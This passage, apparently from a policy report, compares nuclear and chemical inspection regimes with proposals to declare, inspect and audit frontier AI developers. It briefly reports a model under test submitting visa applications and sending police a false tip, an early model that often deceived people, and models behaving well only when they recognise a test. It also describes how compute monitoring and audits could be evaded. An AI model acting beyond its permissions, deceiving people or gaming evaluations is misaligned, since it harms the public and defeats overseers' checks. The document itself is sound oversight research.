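Declarations and inspections don't work without the country's cooperation. Iran has not allowed inspectors back into the nuclear facilities that Israel and the US bombed in June 2025. France, Germany, the UK and the US said in *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) that the IAEA could not draw a conclusion for 2025 about material it had been unable to verify, including 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. If all of it is enriched to 60%, it contains 264 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Iran also declared an enrichment plant at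 Isfahan in 2025 but has still not let anyone inspect it, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

The IAEA cannot force its way into a site, but it can officially report what it has been unable to check, and other governments can act on that report. No public body has a comparable role for frontier AI.

### Chemicals by the tonne

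Chemical inspectors deal with thousands of private factories that make ordinary products. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons entirely, but many of the ingredients also go into plastics, inks and pesticides. The Convention therefore sorts chemicals into three schedules by how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague inspects the sites. The table gives sample thresholds, which are lower for a few of the more toxic chemicals in Schedule 2.

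| Schedule | Example | A site must declare | Routine inspections cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: few uses except as weapons | Sarin, a nerve agent | 100 grams or more a year made for medical or pharmaceutical research | All declared facilities; a country may have no more than 1 tonne in total |
| 2: limited commercial use | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and to make mustard gas | More than 1 tonne a year made, processed or consumed | More than 10 tonnes |
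| 3: large commercial use | Phosgene, used in plastics and as a weapon in the First World War | More than 30 tonnes a year made | More than 200 tonnes |

Setting the declaration threshold below the inspection threshold lets the OPCW monitor factories that it does not routinely visit. If a plant makes 100 tonnes of phosgene a year, the OPCW knows where it is and will notice if its output doubles. The Convention also covers large plants that make none of the listed chemicals, because some of these plants could switch to making weapons. They account for most of the industrial sites that countries declare. This part of the regime comes close to regulating what a factory could do, though it still uses tonnage to decide which factories to include.

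The OPCW gives 48 hours' notice of a routine inspection at a Schedule 2 site and 120 hours at a Schedule 3 site. Inspectors compare the plant with its declaration and look for signs of undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals. Before the pandemic, they carried out about 240 industrial inspections a year.

Members can also request a challenge inspection of any place in another member state, declared or not. The accused state cannot refuse, and the OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. In nearly thirty years, no member has requested one. An accuser would have to risk being wrong in public, revealing what its intelligence agencies know, or provoking a request in return. A 1998 US law also weakened the rule against refusal by allowing the president to refuse a challenge inspection on national security grounds. The threat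 of inspection may still deter some cheating, but it is hard to know how much.

Negotiators expected factories to worry about trade secrets, so the Convention provides for managed access. During a challenge inspection, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and have inspectors choose a random selection of rooms to enter rather than entering all of them. It may also limit chemical analysis to checking whether a listed chemical is present, so that inspectors learn nothing else about the product. If the host restricts access, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors in some other way, so a company cannot block an inspection simply by citing trade secrets.

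### Why biological weapons have no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a class of weapons but provides no way to verify compliance. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where five countries have a veto. The Soviet Union joined the Convention and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme. When anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Outsiders could not settle the question until Russia's government acknowledged the military's role in 1992.

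Members of the Biological Weapons Convention started negotiating a verification protocol in 1995. Under the 2001 draft, countries would have declared their biodefence programmes, vaccine plants and most secure laboratories, and accepted visits to declared sites and investigations of suspected breaches. The negotiations required consensus, and they collapsed after the US rejected the draft that July.

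American officials had two main objections. They thought the visits would not catch a cheat, because making a weapon takes much the same microbes and fermenters as making a vaccine, and a small culture can grow into a large one within days. They also thought the visits would expose the secrets of drug companies and of American biodefence. Supporters, including EU governments, replied that even imperfect checks would make cheating riskier and more expensive.

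The chemical industry's experience counts against the objection about secrets, because managed access has let inspectors work in commercial plants since 1997. The objection about detection is harder to answer. Biology has no equivalent of the nuclear "significant quantity", because a few cells can grow into any amount, so inspectors have no obvious way to decide how much to check. Anyone designing inspections for AI has to find something to track that is harder to multiply than microbes are.

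### What AI developers could declare

Computing power is the best candidate for declarations and inspections in AI, because training a frontier model takes many expensive chips, a lot of electricity and weeks or months of work. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that developers notify the government before each large training run. They would later have to submit a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, as nuclear power plant operators do. Operators of the largest data centres would send auditors anonymised reports on how their chips were used, and inspectors could eventually visit to check the reports and make sure nobody had tampered with the chips.

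Belfield was building on the reporting duties in President Biden's executive order, since revoked. State laws have restored a small part of the idea, but a full system would cover more:

| What a developer declares | What an inspector could check | What could still escape |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs, planned and finished | Logs, electricity use, billing records | A run divided among several data centres |
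| Computing power owned or rented | Chips on site, serial numbers, purchases | Chips bought through another company |
| Results of dangerous-capability tests | Full test records, repeat tests on the model | Ability the testers failed to elicit |
| Use of unreleased models inside the company | Access logs, interviews with staff | Use that nobody logged |
| Incidents | System logs, records of those affected | Incidents the developer never noticed |

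Compute can be accounted for a little like plutonium, because a chip that spends an hour on one job cannot spend the same hour on another. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second, and that a training run achieves 40% of the peak. The centre can perform

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19

operations per second, or about 3.5 × 10^24 a day. It would reach California's threshold of 10^26 in 29 days. An inspector who wanted to discover an undeclared run before it crossed the threshold would therefore have to check at least monthly, which happens to match the IAEA's goal for highly enriched uranium.

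The calculation also shows how accurate the centre's records would have to be. Over a year, the centre could perform about 1.3 × 10^27 operations, so a secret run of 10^26 would take up 8% of its capacity. If records of ordinary work, such as answering customers' questions, were off by 10%, the error could hide the run, just as accounting errors can hide stolen plutonium at a large plant. The same run would take up a smaller share of a larger data centre's capacity.

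Ansari reviews the technical means of checking such records. Regulators could already use the logs of chip-hours, electricity and network traffic that cloud companies keep for billing, but one company's logs do not cover work that a customer has moved to another. Software trained on such signals has identified AI training with 95% accuracy. Because most jobs are not large training runs, most of the jobs it flags could still be false alarms. If 10 out of 1,000 jobs were large training runs, and the software was wrong 5% of the time for both kinds, it would flag about 50 other jobs along with nine or ten large runs. Nobody has systematically tested how well the software detects training that a developer has disguised.

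Electricity use is harder to hide, and infrared images can reveal an undeclared data centre by its heat. But a climate simulation can draw power much like a training run does. Belfield describes a more targeted check: an auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. If a chip does not respond in time, it may be busy with a run that the operator did not report. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, much as a chemical inspector may learn only whether a listed substance is present.

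A meter inside each chip would be more reliable. The H100 already counts its operations, but the counters were designed for finding faults, and the operator can access them through the chip's own software. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become widespread enough. If work had begun when his paper appeared in April 2026, they would be ready between late 2031 and 2034. More generally, he finds that the tools a treaty would most depend on are the least developed. He argues that tampering with a chip need not be impossible, as long as it leaves evidence. The IAEA's seals meet the same standard, since anyone can cut one but the inspectors would notice.

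### The October 2026 demand for incident reports

In October 2026, the US government asked for declarations about AI. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, reported for Axios that Anthropic had told the State Department that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form during testing, one in May and 19 in August. The department had processed none of them. An Anthropic model had also sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide.

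On 9 October, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials responsible for AI, responded with a statement to the whole industry. The officials wrote that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models", repair the harm and introduce safeguards against a repeat. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," they added. Until then, the administration had described its approach to AI companies as voluntary.

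As a reporting rule, the statement is much less detailed than the state laws. It does not define an incident or specify how soon "immediately" is, whereas California's law does both, though narrowly. It mentions a memorandum of understanding with the leading developers but no statute, and Curi and colleagues found no indication of how the government would punish a company that failed to report an incident. The demand may have more force than its text suggests, because one of the group's co-chairs, Andrew Ferguson, also heads the Federal Trade Commission, which can subpoena companies and sue them for deception.

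It is also usefully broader than the state laws. A false visa application shows that a model under test could act in the outside world, but it hurts nobody and would probably not count as a critical safety incident in California.

Nuclear inspectors usually deal with governments that know what they have built, even if they lie about it. Anthropic, by contrast, discovered these incidents in late September, about four months after the first application. A developer can declare only what it has noticed, so an inspector would have to check how well the company monitors its models, as well as whether it reported what it found.

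### Where AI differs from plutonium

An inventory count eventually reveals the theft of 8 kilograms of plutonium, but it would not reveal that someone had copied a model's weights, because the original stays in place. A model with 400 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 800 gigabytes and fits on one portable drive. To look for copying, inspectors could check the network for large outgoing transfers and review who had access to the file.

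Belfield considers the objection that AI is "intangible digital software" and replies that training is very tangible, since it needs huge amounts of equipment and energy. This is a good reason to inspect training, but it does not help once training is over, because anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model with a tiny fraction of the hardware.

Nuclear accounting works because plutonium does not appear from nowhere, and 8 kilograms will be as dangerous next year as they are today. AI capability has neither property. A developer can make an existing model more capable with better tools or instructions, and can train a small model on a large one's answers, which passes on much of the large model's ability without reducing it. Compute is therefore easier to account for than capability, but an accurate account of compute might miss a dangerous model. Al Ramiah and colleagues nevertheless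 prefer compute as the trigger for international action, because tests for dangerous abilities cannot detect dangers that nobody has thought of. The argument has some force, but training compute does not reveal those dangers either, and only identifies the models in which they are most likely to appear first.

After an inspection, the developer might also train the model further, connect it to new tools or remove the filters that were in place during the test. Inspectors could borrow the idea of the seal by recording a cryptographic hash of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. If the code was different at the next visit, they would know that the weights had changed. The hash would not detect changes to the model's tools or instructions, so the developer would have to declare those changes separately, as nuclear operators must declare changes to the design of a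 plant.

AI control has some advantages over nuclear control. Belfield notes that each controlled nuclear good has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. He expects frontier regulation to concern only five to ten developers, whereas the IAEA has to cover 190 countries.

### Managed access to a model

Developers will probably object to inspection for the same reason governments did in 1969 and drug companies did in 2001. Their training methods and weights are valuable, and an inspector could leak them or take a job with a competitor. Managed access is a reasonable model for handling this. Inspectors could work on the company's premises, on a computer with no outside connection, and query the model without holding a copy of it. The company could hide its training code while showing the complete records of its dangerous-capability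 tests. Inspectors, not the company, would choose at random which records to open or which tests to repeat.

Inspectors would need only a yes or no answer to some questions, such as whether a training run exceeded 10^26 operations or whether the model on sale has the same hash as the one the company tested. They could check these without learning how the company trained the model. But to decide whether a model could replace scarce weapons experts, they would need to see detailed conversations and judge them.

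The duty to offer an alternative matters as much as the right to withhold. Anthropic was under no such duty when it redacted much of the evidence behind METR's review of its research pace. Nuclear inspectors also keep a great deal confidential, and even the IAEA's latest report on Iran became public through a leak. But their secrecy is easier to accept because they answer to a public authority, a board of governments that receives the agency's findings and can pass resolutions and refer a case to the Security Council.

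### An international agency for AI

Several governments and public figures, including the UN Secretary-General, suggested an "IAEA for AI" in 2023. Belfield develops the suggestion into a proposal for an International AI Agency that would set common standards, monitor compliance and help spread the benefits of AI, just as the IAEA both promotes and inspects nuclear energy. The agency would grow out of cooperation between national AI safety institutes, which would begin by sharing test results and comparing developers' published policies with independent evaluators' findings, with audits of data centres coming last.

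Belfield proposes access to chips as the incentive for joining. Countries that did not regulate frontier AI to the agency's standard would not be allowed to import the most advanced chips. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has a similar bargain, in which countries accept inspections in exchange for access to peaceful nuclear technology. The incentive would work only while a few countries control the chip supply, and Ansari warns that this period may end before the necessary monitoring tools are ready.

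Belfield also discusses an alternative modeled on the International Civil Aviation Organization. An international agency would certify that each country regulates its own developers properly, without inspecting the developers itself. That would be less intrusive, and governments might agree to it more readily. But the agency would be relying on national regulators, and a regulator whose government wanted to protect its leading company would have a reason to overlook violations.

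Al Ramiah and colleagues go further than either proposal. They want a global registry of advanced chips that records every sale, and limits built into the chips that would automatically stop any training run above the permitted size. The IAEA can only detect diversion and report it, whereas a working chip limit would prevent the run. Such a limit would require the secure hardware that nobody has yet built, and an agreement on who may change the limit.

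Critics of the 2023 suggestion objected that governments had agreed on the danger of nuclear weapons when they founded the IAEA in 1957, but did not agree on the danger of frontier AI. Belfield saw "a remarkable degree of agreement" in 2024 and hoped that shared tests would produce the remaining agreement. He also pointed out that the first nuclear safeguards, in the late 1950s and early 1960s, covered only research reactors and small power reactors, which is a fair argument for starting with modest declarations. However, the record in Iraq suggests that a modest system can look adequate for two decades because its inspectors never visit the places where it would fail.

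### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

Britain put forward the most recent plan on 30 November 2026, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI. He hopes to agree it during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks, and the public should be able to trust that AI serves good ends.

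Reporting and independent checks are the beginnings of a system of declarations and inspections. Burnham went slightly further in Parliament than in the written announcement, suggesting that the experts be "potentially embedded within the AI labs", according to a transcript published by the MP Liam Byrne (Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Resident inspectors would see a model being developed and would be much harder to surprise than inspectors who visited twice a year. They would also depend on daily cooperation from the people they were checking, and might come to see things as those people do.

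Byrne asked whether the companies would accept such principles, given how much of METR's evidence Anthropic had redacted. Burnham said he had spoken to leading developers, including Anthropic, and that some people in the industry had told the government intervention was needed. The companies have not said publicly what access they would grant, and the government has not said what would happen if they refused.

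The Compact has no draft text yet. The UK's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and its experts are offering to evaluate companies' models in the meantime. Britain has decided to seek international agreement before it introduces its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Until there is an international agreement or a British law, British evaluators will see only what developers choose to show them.

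## How an outside audit of a frontier developer works

In an outside audit, people who do not work for a company examine it and report a conclusion that others can rely on without seeing the evidence. Investors trust company accounts because an independent accountant has examined the ledgers, which few investors ever see. METR did an early version of this for AI when it reviewed Anthropic's Risk Reports, reading private material and publishing its judgment.

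*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed plan for auditing AI developers. Under this plan, a third party rigorously verifies a developer's claims about safety and security, and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor must have deep and secure access to non-public information. The paper's 48 contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that could do this work, so some of them would benefit if the plan succeeded, though it would also put those organisations under much stricter rules than they have now.

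### From the contract to the corrected report

Suppose a developer's framework has a biological threshold worded like OpenAI's High level, which a model reaches when it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. The developer promises in the framework to filter every outside user's requests to any model at that level. The filter must block at least 90% of the dangerous requests in the developer's own test, and staff must repeat the test every quarter.

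The company and the auditor first sign a contract that sets which models, uses and months the auditor will examine. If this scope is too narrow, the report can be accurate and still mislead, a mistake that Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. The auditor might examine the best-known product while a riskier internal version runs with fewer controls, or test a configuration that the company changes a week later. An audit limited to Anthropic's public products could not have discovered that the company's biological filters were off for contractors' conversations for almost a year. Under the plan, auditors should therefore consider the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions, even when they concentrate on one model.

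The next step is to set the criteria. In a compliance audit, these are the promises in the version of the framework that applied on each date, because the developer may have rewritten it during the audited period. If a promise is ambiguous, the auditor should write down an interpretation before seeing any results. OpenAI and the Midas Project argued over the meaning of "in conjunction with" only after the model was on sale. Safety audits work best against a defined set of expectations, as an expert told CIO Dive when California passed its first bills on AI auditing.

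Auditors distinguish three levels of access to a model. Black-box access lets them send requests and read the answers, much as a customer does. Gray-box access adds some of the model's internal data, and white-box access gives them everything, including the weights. To test a biological threshold, the auditor also needs a version of the model without its filters and trained refusals.

The weakest evidence is a written statement from the company. Better evidence includes logs, records of the meeting where managers approved the release, and interviews with staff about what happens in practice. In the example, the auditor would find out when the company decided the model had reached the threshold and check that the filter was running before the release. The auditor would also collect the raw results of all four quarterly tests, including any that staff had run twice.

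The auditor then runs their own tests. They might repeat a sample of the company's evaluations and confirm that they are testing the model customers use. The company should not be able to watch these tests, because it might train the filter on the auditor's questions, which would make them useless the following year.

The auditor sends the company a draft of the findings. The company may correct factual errors but should have no say over the conclusions. The company may also fix faults before the report comes out. Penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their own computers, work with their clients this way, and it makes systems safer sooner. But if the final report describes only the repaired system, readers will not learn that the company had broken its promise for, say, six months. If the company withholds something without an adequate reason, Brundage and colleagues want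 the auditor to draw an unfavourable conclusion.

The audit report should include the scope, the conclusions, the reasoning behind them and how much confidence readers can have in them. The public may get a summary or a redacted copy, while the company's board and sometimes a regulator get the full text. The report should also list the changes that would make each conclusion expire, such as a new version of the model or a change to the filter.

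### How a developer can pass one audit and fail another

If the auditor in the example finds that the filter ran every day, that staff did all four tests on time and that the worst result was 93%, the company has kept its promise and passes the compliance audit.

Someone carrying out an adequacy assessment would ask how often a determined person could get through. If each dangerous request has a 7% chance of getting past the filter, and the chances are independent, the probability that at least one of 20 requests succeeds is

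1 − 0.93^20 ≈ 0.77

or about 77%. The assessor might also notice that the company's test contains only plainly worded requests. Suppose the filter blocks just 60% of a new set in which the assessor has disguised the purpose. Five attempts would then succeed at least once about 92% of the time. The framework does not require the company to close an account after blocked requests, so nothing stops the person from trying again. The assessor could reasonably conclude that the safeguard is inadequate, although the company has done everything it promised.

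The company could fairly reply that an attacker would need many correct answers, as well as laboratory skill, to make a weapon. It could also easily close each account after three blocked requests. An attacker would then have about a 20% chance (1 − 0.93^3) of getting a plainly worded request through before the account was closed, and would need a new account after that. Whether that is enough depends on how easily people can open accounts and how much harm one answer could do. Competent assessors could disagree about that, though probably not about whether the filter was running in March.

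An adequacy assessment also needs a standard from outside the company. Brundage and colleagues suggest using regulations and the best practice in the industry. California's SB 53 does not supply such a standard. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) points out that a company could lawfully announce that it does essentially nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant.

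### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell how far to trust an audit report, because auditors who spend three weeks with a model cannot know as much as those who spend three years inside the company. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Time and rough cost | Access | What an auditor could conclude | What could still escape |
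|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Black-box access to several versions, with filters on or off; the model's written reasoning; a few internal documents | The tests found no evidence of a dangerous ability | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; practice that differs from the documents; undisclosed systems |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Gray-box access; samples of training and test logs; records of decisions and computing use; interviews | The company's tests give the reported results when repeated, and staff followed the release procedure | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
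| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models; continuous monitoring; any record or member of staff | The company has carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; tampered hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs throughout; surprise inspections; hardware tests by several independent teams | The company kept to agreed limits, even if it tried to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

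At AAL-1 and AAL-2, auditors look mainly for mistakes and carelessness, and assume the company is not actively deceiving them. AAL-3 auditors can detect most concealment. AAL-4 borrows from arms control and is meant to satisfy a rival government. The plan recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026, the plan estimated that AAL-2 could be ready by the middle of the year, and that AAL-3 and AAL-4 might be possible in early and late 2027, respectively, if serious investment began soon.

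Even an AAL-2 audit would cost little compared with what these companies spend. A million-dollar audit would add 1% to an annual research budget of $100 million.

The promises in developers' frameworks need different levels of audit. An AAL-1 auditor can test whether a model helps with biology, though the results are uncertain. Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends on the company's internal records, so an auditor would need at least AAL-2 access to judge it. OpenAI's promise to halt development at the Critical level is the hardest to check. An AAL-2 auditor could read the order to stop, but would have to take the company's word that no training was continuing elsewhere. Confirming the halt would require an AAL-3 auditor with an account of all the company's computing power.

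### What outside testers have had so far

Most testers have had much less access than even AAL-1 requires. Brundage and colleagues found that, at the end of 2025, most had only the access any customer had. A few got early or privileged access under confidential contracts, whose terms regulators and the public could rarely see. The work usually ended with a single report, and companies often updated their systems afterwards without letting the testers examine them again.

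METR's 2025 report on GPT-5 is unusually open about the terms under which METR worked. METR had access to the model for about four weeks before its release and could read the model's written reasoning. OpenAI also gave METR some background information, which METR had little means of checking. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before METR published it.

Government testers have sometimes had more access. Britain's AI Security Institute and the American institute that later became CAISI tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it in October 2024. They published a joint report the following month, after the release. In 2025, OpenAI gave the British institute versions of its models with some guardrails removed, unreleased prototypes of its biological safeguards, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor users' requests.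 OpenAI said the institute sent back more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. Brundage and colleagues count the two institutes' work as evidence that outside testing leads developers to fix problems before release. But the institutes tested by invitation, and neither could block a release.

An audit's findings also depend on which version of the model the testers receive. In 2025, Apollo Research examined an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised against releasing it because it deceived people so often. Anthropic trained the model further and published the advice in its system card. Apollo's warning was useful, but customers never received the version it concerned. A good report on an early version wouldn't cover the released model either, which is more serious if later training makes the model more dangerous.

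In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a team from METR "employee-like access". According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it wants outsiders to see that material and publish reasoned conclusions. This access might let METR reach conclusions that no earlier outside tester could, although Anthropic still chose its own evaluators.

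### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor who depends on a client for future work has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, two companies that collapsed after accounting frauds, as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. AI evaluators rely on developers for access to models and sometimes for money, and they could lose both if they write a critical report.

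The best experimental evidence on this problem comes from Indian factories. Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required many polluting plants to commission a yearly environmental audit. The plants chose and paid their auditors, who measured the pollution and sent their reports to the state regulator. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested a different arrangement over two years at 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat.

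About half of the plants, chosen at random, stayed under the old system. The other half got several changes at once. Their auditors were assigned at random and received a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (dust and soot). The engineers found that 59% actually did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new arrangement, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant was within a limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, which suggests that the improvement came from the incentives rather than from choosing more honest auditors.

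The plants responded by cutting their average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which also had the most to fear from the regulator because it could order them to close. Honest reports probably reduced pollution because they went to a regulator with the power to act on them.

The trial cannot show which change mattered most, since the researchers introduced most of them together. It also had hundreds of clients, whereas a market for frontier AI audits would have about five. The features would carry over to such a small market unevenly:

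| Feature in Gujarat | In a market with about five clients |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | Weaker as a lottery, because the same pairs would soon meet again, but an authority could still choose the auditor and rotate them |
| Payment from a central pool | Easy to copy by charging every developer a fee, as long as none can leave the scheme |
| Repeat measurements | Possible for logs, dates and test scores; much harder for judgments of adequacy |
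| Bonus for accuracy | Suitable only where a second team can establish the right answer |

Taking the choice of auditor away from the client is probably even more important with five clients than with 473. An auditor in Gujarat who offended one plant could look for work at hundreds of others, while an AI auditor who lost one client would lose a fifth of the market. A central pool would remove auditors' dependence on clients' fees, but they would still need each company's permission to see its models unless the law gave them a right of access. Brundage and colleagues require that auditors be paid by someone other than the client only at AAL-3 and above. The Gujarat evidence strongly supports starting earlier, since the false readings there came from routine audits similar to AAL-1.

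CAISI or Britain's AI Security Institute could rerun a random tenth of an auditor's tests on the same version of the model and publish how often the results matched. An auditor who expects this check has a reason to do the tests properly, even if the developer is paying for the audit.

*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have also been attacked for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long funded work on AI risk. Such ties could make an evaluator too severe as easily as too lenient. Repeating the measurements would help here too, because it would catch errors in either direction.

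### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed a voluntary agreement that includes independent audits. Its formal name is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Trump also planned a ten-member board to oversee AI safety (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

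The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's Super Intelligence Force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each of them then agreed to do:

- by 31 December 2026, form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls
- by 31 January 2027, have minimum internal standards for those controls in place and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

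The companies have no date by which the auditors must finish, and Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that they face no penalty for missing the deadlines. An auditor hired in December could also start work a month before the company must have standards to audit its controls against. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract for a three-week AAL-1 audit of one model.

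Each company will hire its own auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did under the old system. The accord is still useful because companies that had never let an auditor in will have to find one and negotiate access. Later rules could build on these contracts, especially if the companies publish the terms.

### California's ASSURE Act

Four days after that meeting, California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, a bill that would take the choice of auditor away from the developer. Her *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) describes the bill as an extension of SB 53. The state would assign "embedded evaluators" to oversee large developers from the inside. Developers would also have to assess a frontier model for catastrophic risk before using it internally, as well as before releasing it.

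AB 1 would define large developers as companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development, whereas SB 53 defines them by revenue. The bill would also lower the threshold for a frontier model from 10^26 operations to 10^25, the figure the EU uses, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*.

Evaluators inside the company could report to an agency with the power to act. According to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), the Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders, including orders to suspend a model's training, use or release. Developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. The definition of a critical safety incident would expand to cover the kind of loss of control seen in the summer of 2026. Bauer-Kahan notes that it is unclear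 whether even the attack on Hugging Face had to be reported under SB 53.

A companion bill, SB 27, would require monthly, independently verified reports on how developers divide their computing power among research, serving customers and reducing risk. If auditors could verify those figures well, they would have some of the evidence AAL-3 requires, which no outsider has today.

Attorney General Bonta is sponsoring both bills, and Mowshowitz reports that individual employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind support AB 1. The legislature has only just received the bills. Newsweek reports that a draft federal law, the Great American AI Act, would block state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Nobody has formally introduced the draft in Congress, but if it passed as written, it could override some of California's requirements.

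### Objections to outside audits

Developers worry most about secrecy, as they would with government inspectors. An auditor who works for several developers might also unintentionally carry ideas from one to another. Companies considering an acquisition often limit similar risks by having a separate "clean team" read the confidential documents and take no part in decisions where the knowledge would give an unfair advantage. The managed access that chemical inspectors use would suit AI auditors too, and a lead auditor could give each specialist only the material they need. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the British institute have tried out software that lets an evaluator test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets, though only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

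Confidentiality rules should not keep the findings from the authorities. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of AB 1405, an earlier bill on AI auditors, lists when an auditor could disclose a client's information, including under a court order or in response to an official inquiry from a state or federal regulator. Under that wording, a regulator could learn what the auditor knows, but it would first have to know enough to open an inquiry.

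Expertise is scarcer in AI auditing than in accounting. Auditors have to understand how tests go wrong, including when a model behaves well only because it recognises a test. Krywko observes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. The developers already employ many of the people who know how to do this work. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors, in either direction, which would protect independence but shrink the pool further. They suggest that a lead auditor combine specialists in biology, security and governance from several organisations. The small number of clients also helps. If each of five developers needed a team of 15, the whole market would need 75 people at a time, which seems achievable within a few years but not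 by 31 December.

Governments could employ the auditors directly, but they struggle to recruit and keep such specialists. Brundage and colleagues therefore prefer private auditors under government supervision, which could include licensing.

The hardest objection to answer is that audits can give false comfort. Johnson (2026) reports in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits while lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls. Accountants have struggled for decades with an "expectations gap", because the public believes that a clean audit rules out fraud and auditors promise much less. An AI auditor might write that three weeks of tests found no evidence of a dangerous ability, and a customer might read this as proof that the model is safe. In Gujarat, the old audits were arguably worse than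 none because they gave the regulator incorrect official figures.

Assurance levels and expiry conditions partly address this objection. A careful reader can learn from them what the auditor did not check, but most people will see only the headline. A developer might also use a favourable report in court. Brundage and colleagues count this as a benefit, since an audit can help a company show it took reasonable care, but a judge might give the report weight even if the auditor had largely taken the company's statements at face value. Printing "AAL-1, limited assurance" on the first page would at least let opposing lawyers point that out.

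## Licensing the verifiers: the FRONTIER Act

A government can also license private bodies, called independent verification organizations (IVOs), to audit AI developers. Developers must hire one, but they don't need the government's permission to release a model. Officials then have to judge a few verifiers' methods instead of every new model.

The main American proposal of this kind is the FRONTIER Act. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in the House of Representatives in July 2026. An IVO would carry out an adequacy assessment, which none of the state laws requires, and would report to a federal official.

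### Where the idea came from

Gillian Hadfield, an economist and law professor, and Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, described the approach in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). In their design, the government chooses the outcome and licenses private regulators to achieve it. Companies must hire one of these regulators, and the regulators compete to find better and cheaper methods. A regulator whose clients keep missing the target loses its licence.

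Licensing private regulators works best when the government can measure the outcome. If it set a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, it could soon see which regulator's clients were crashing too often. It cannot compare IVOs by counting AI catastrophes, so it has to judge their methods.

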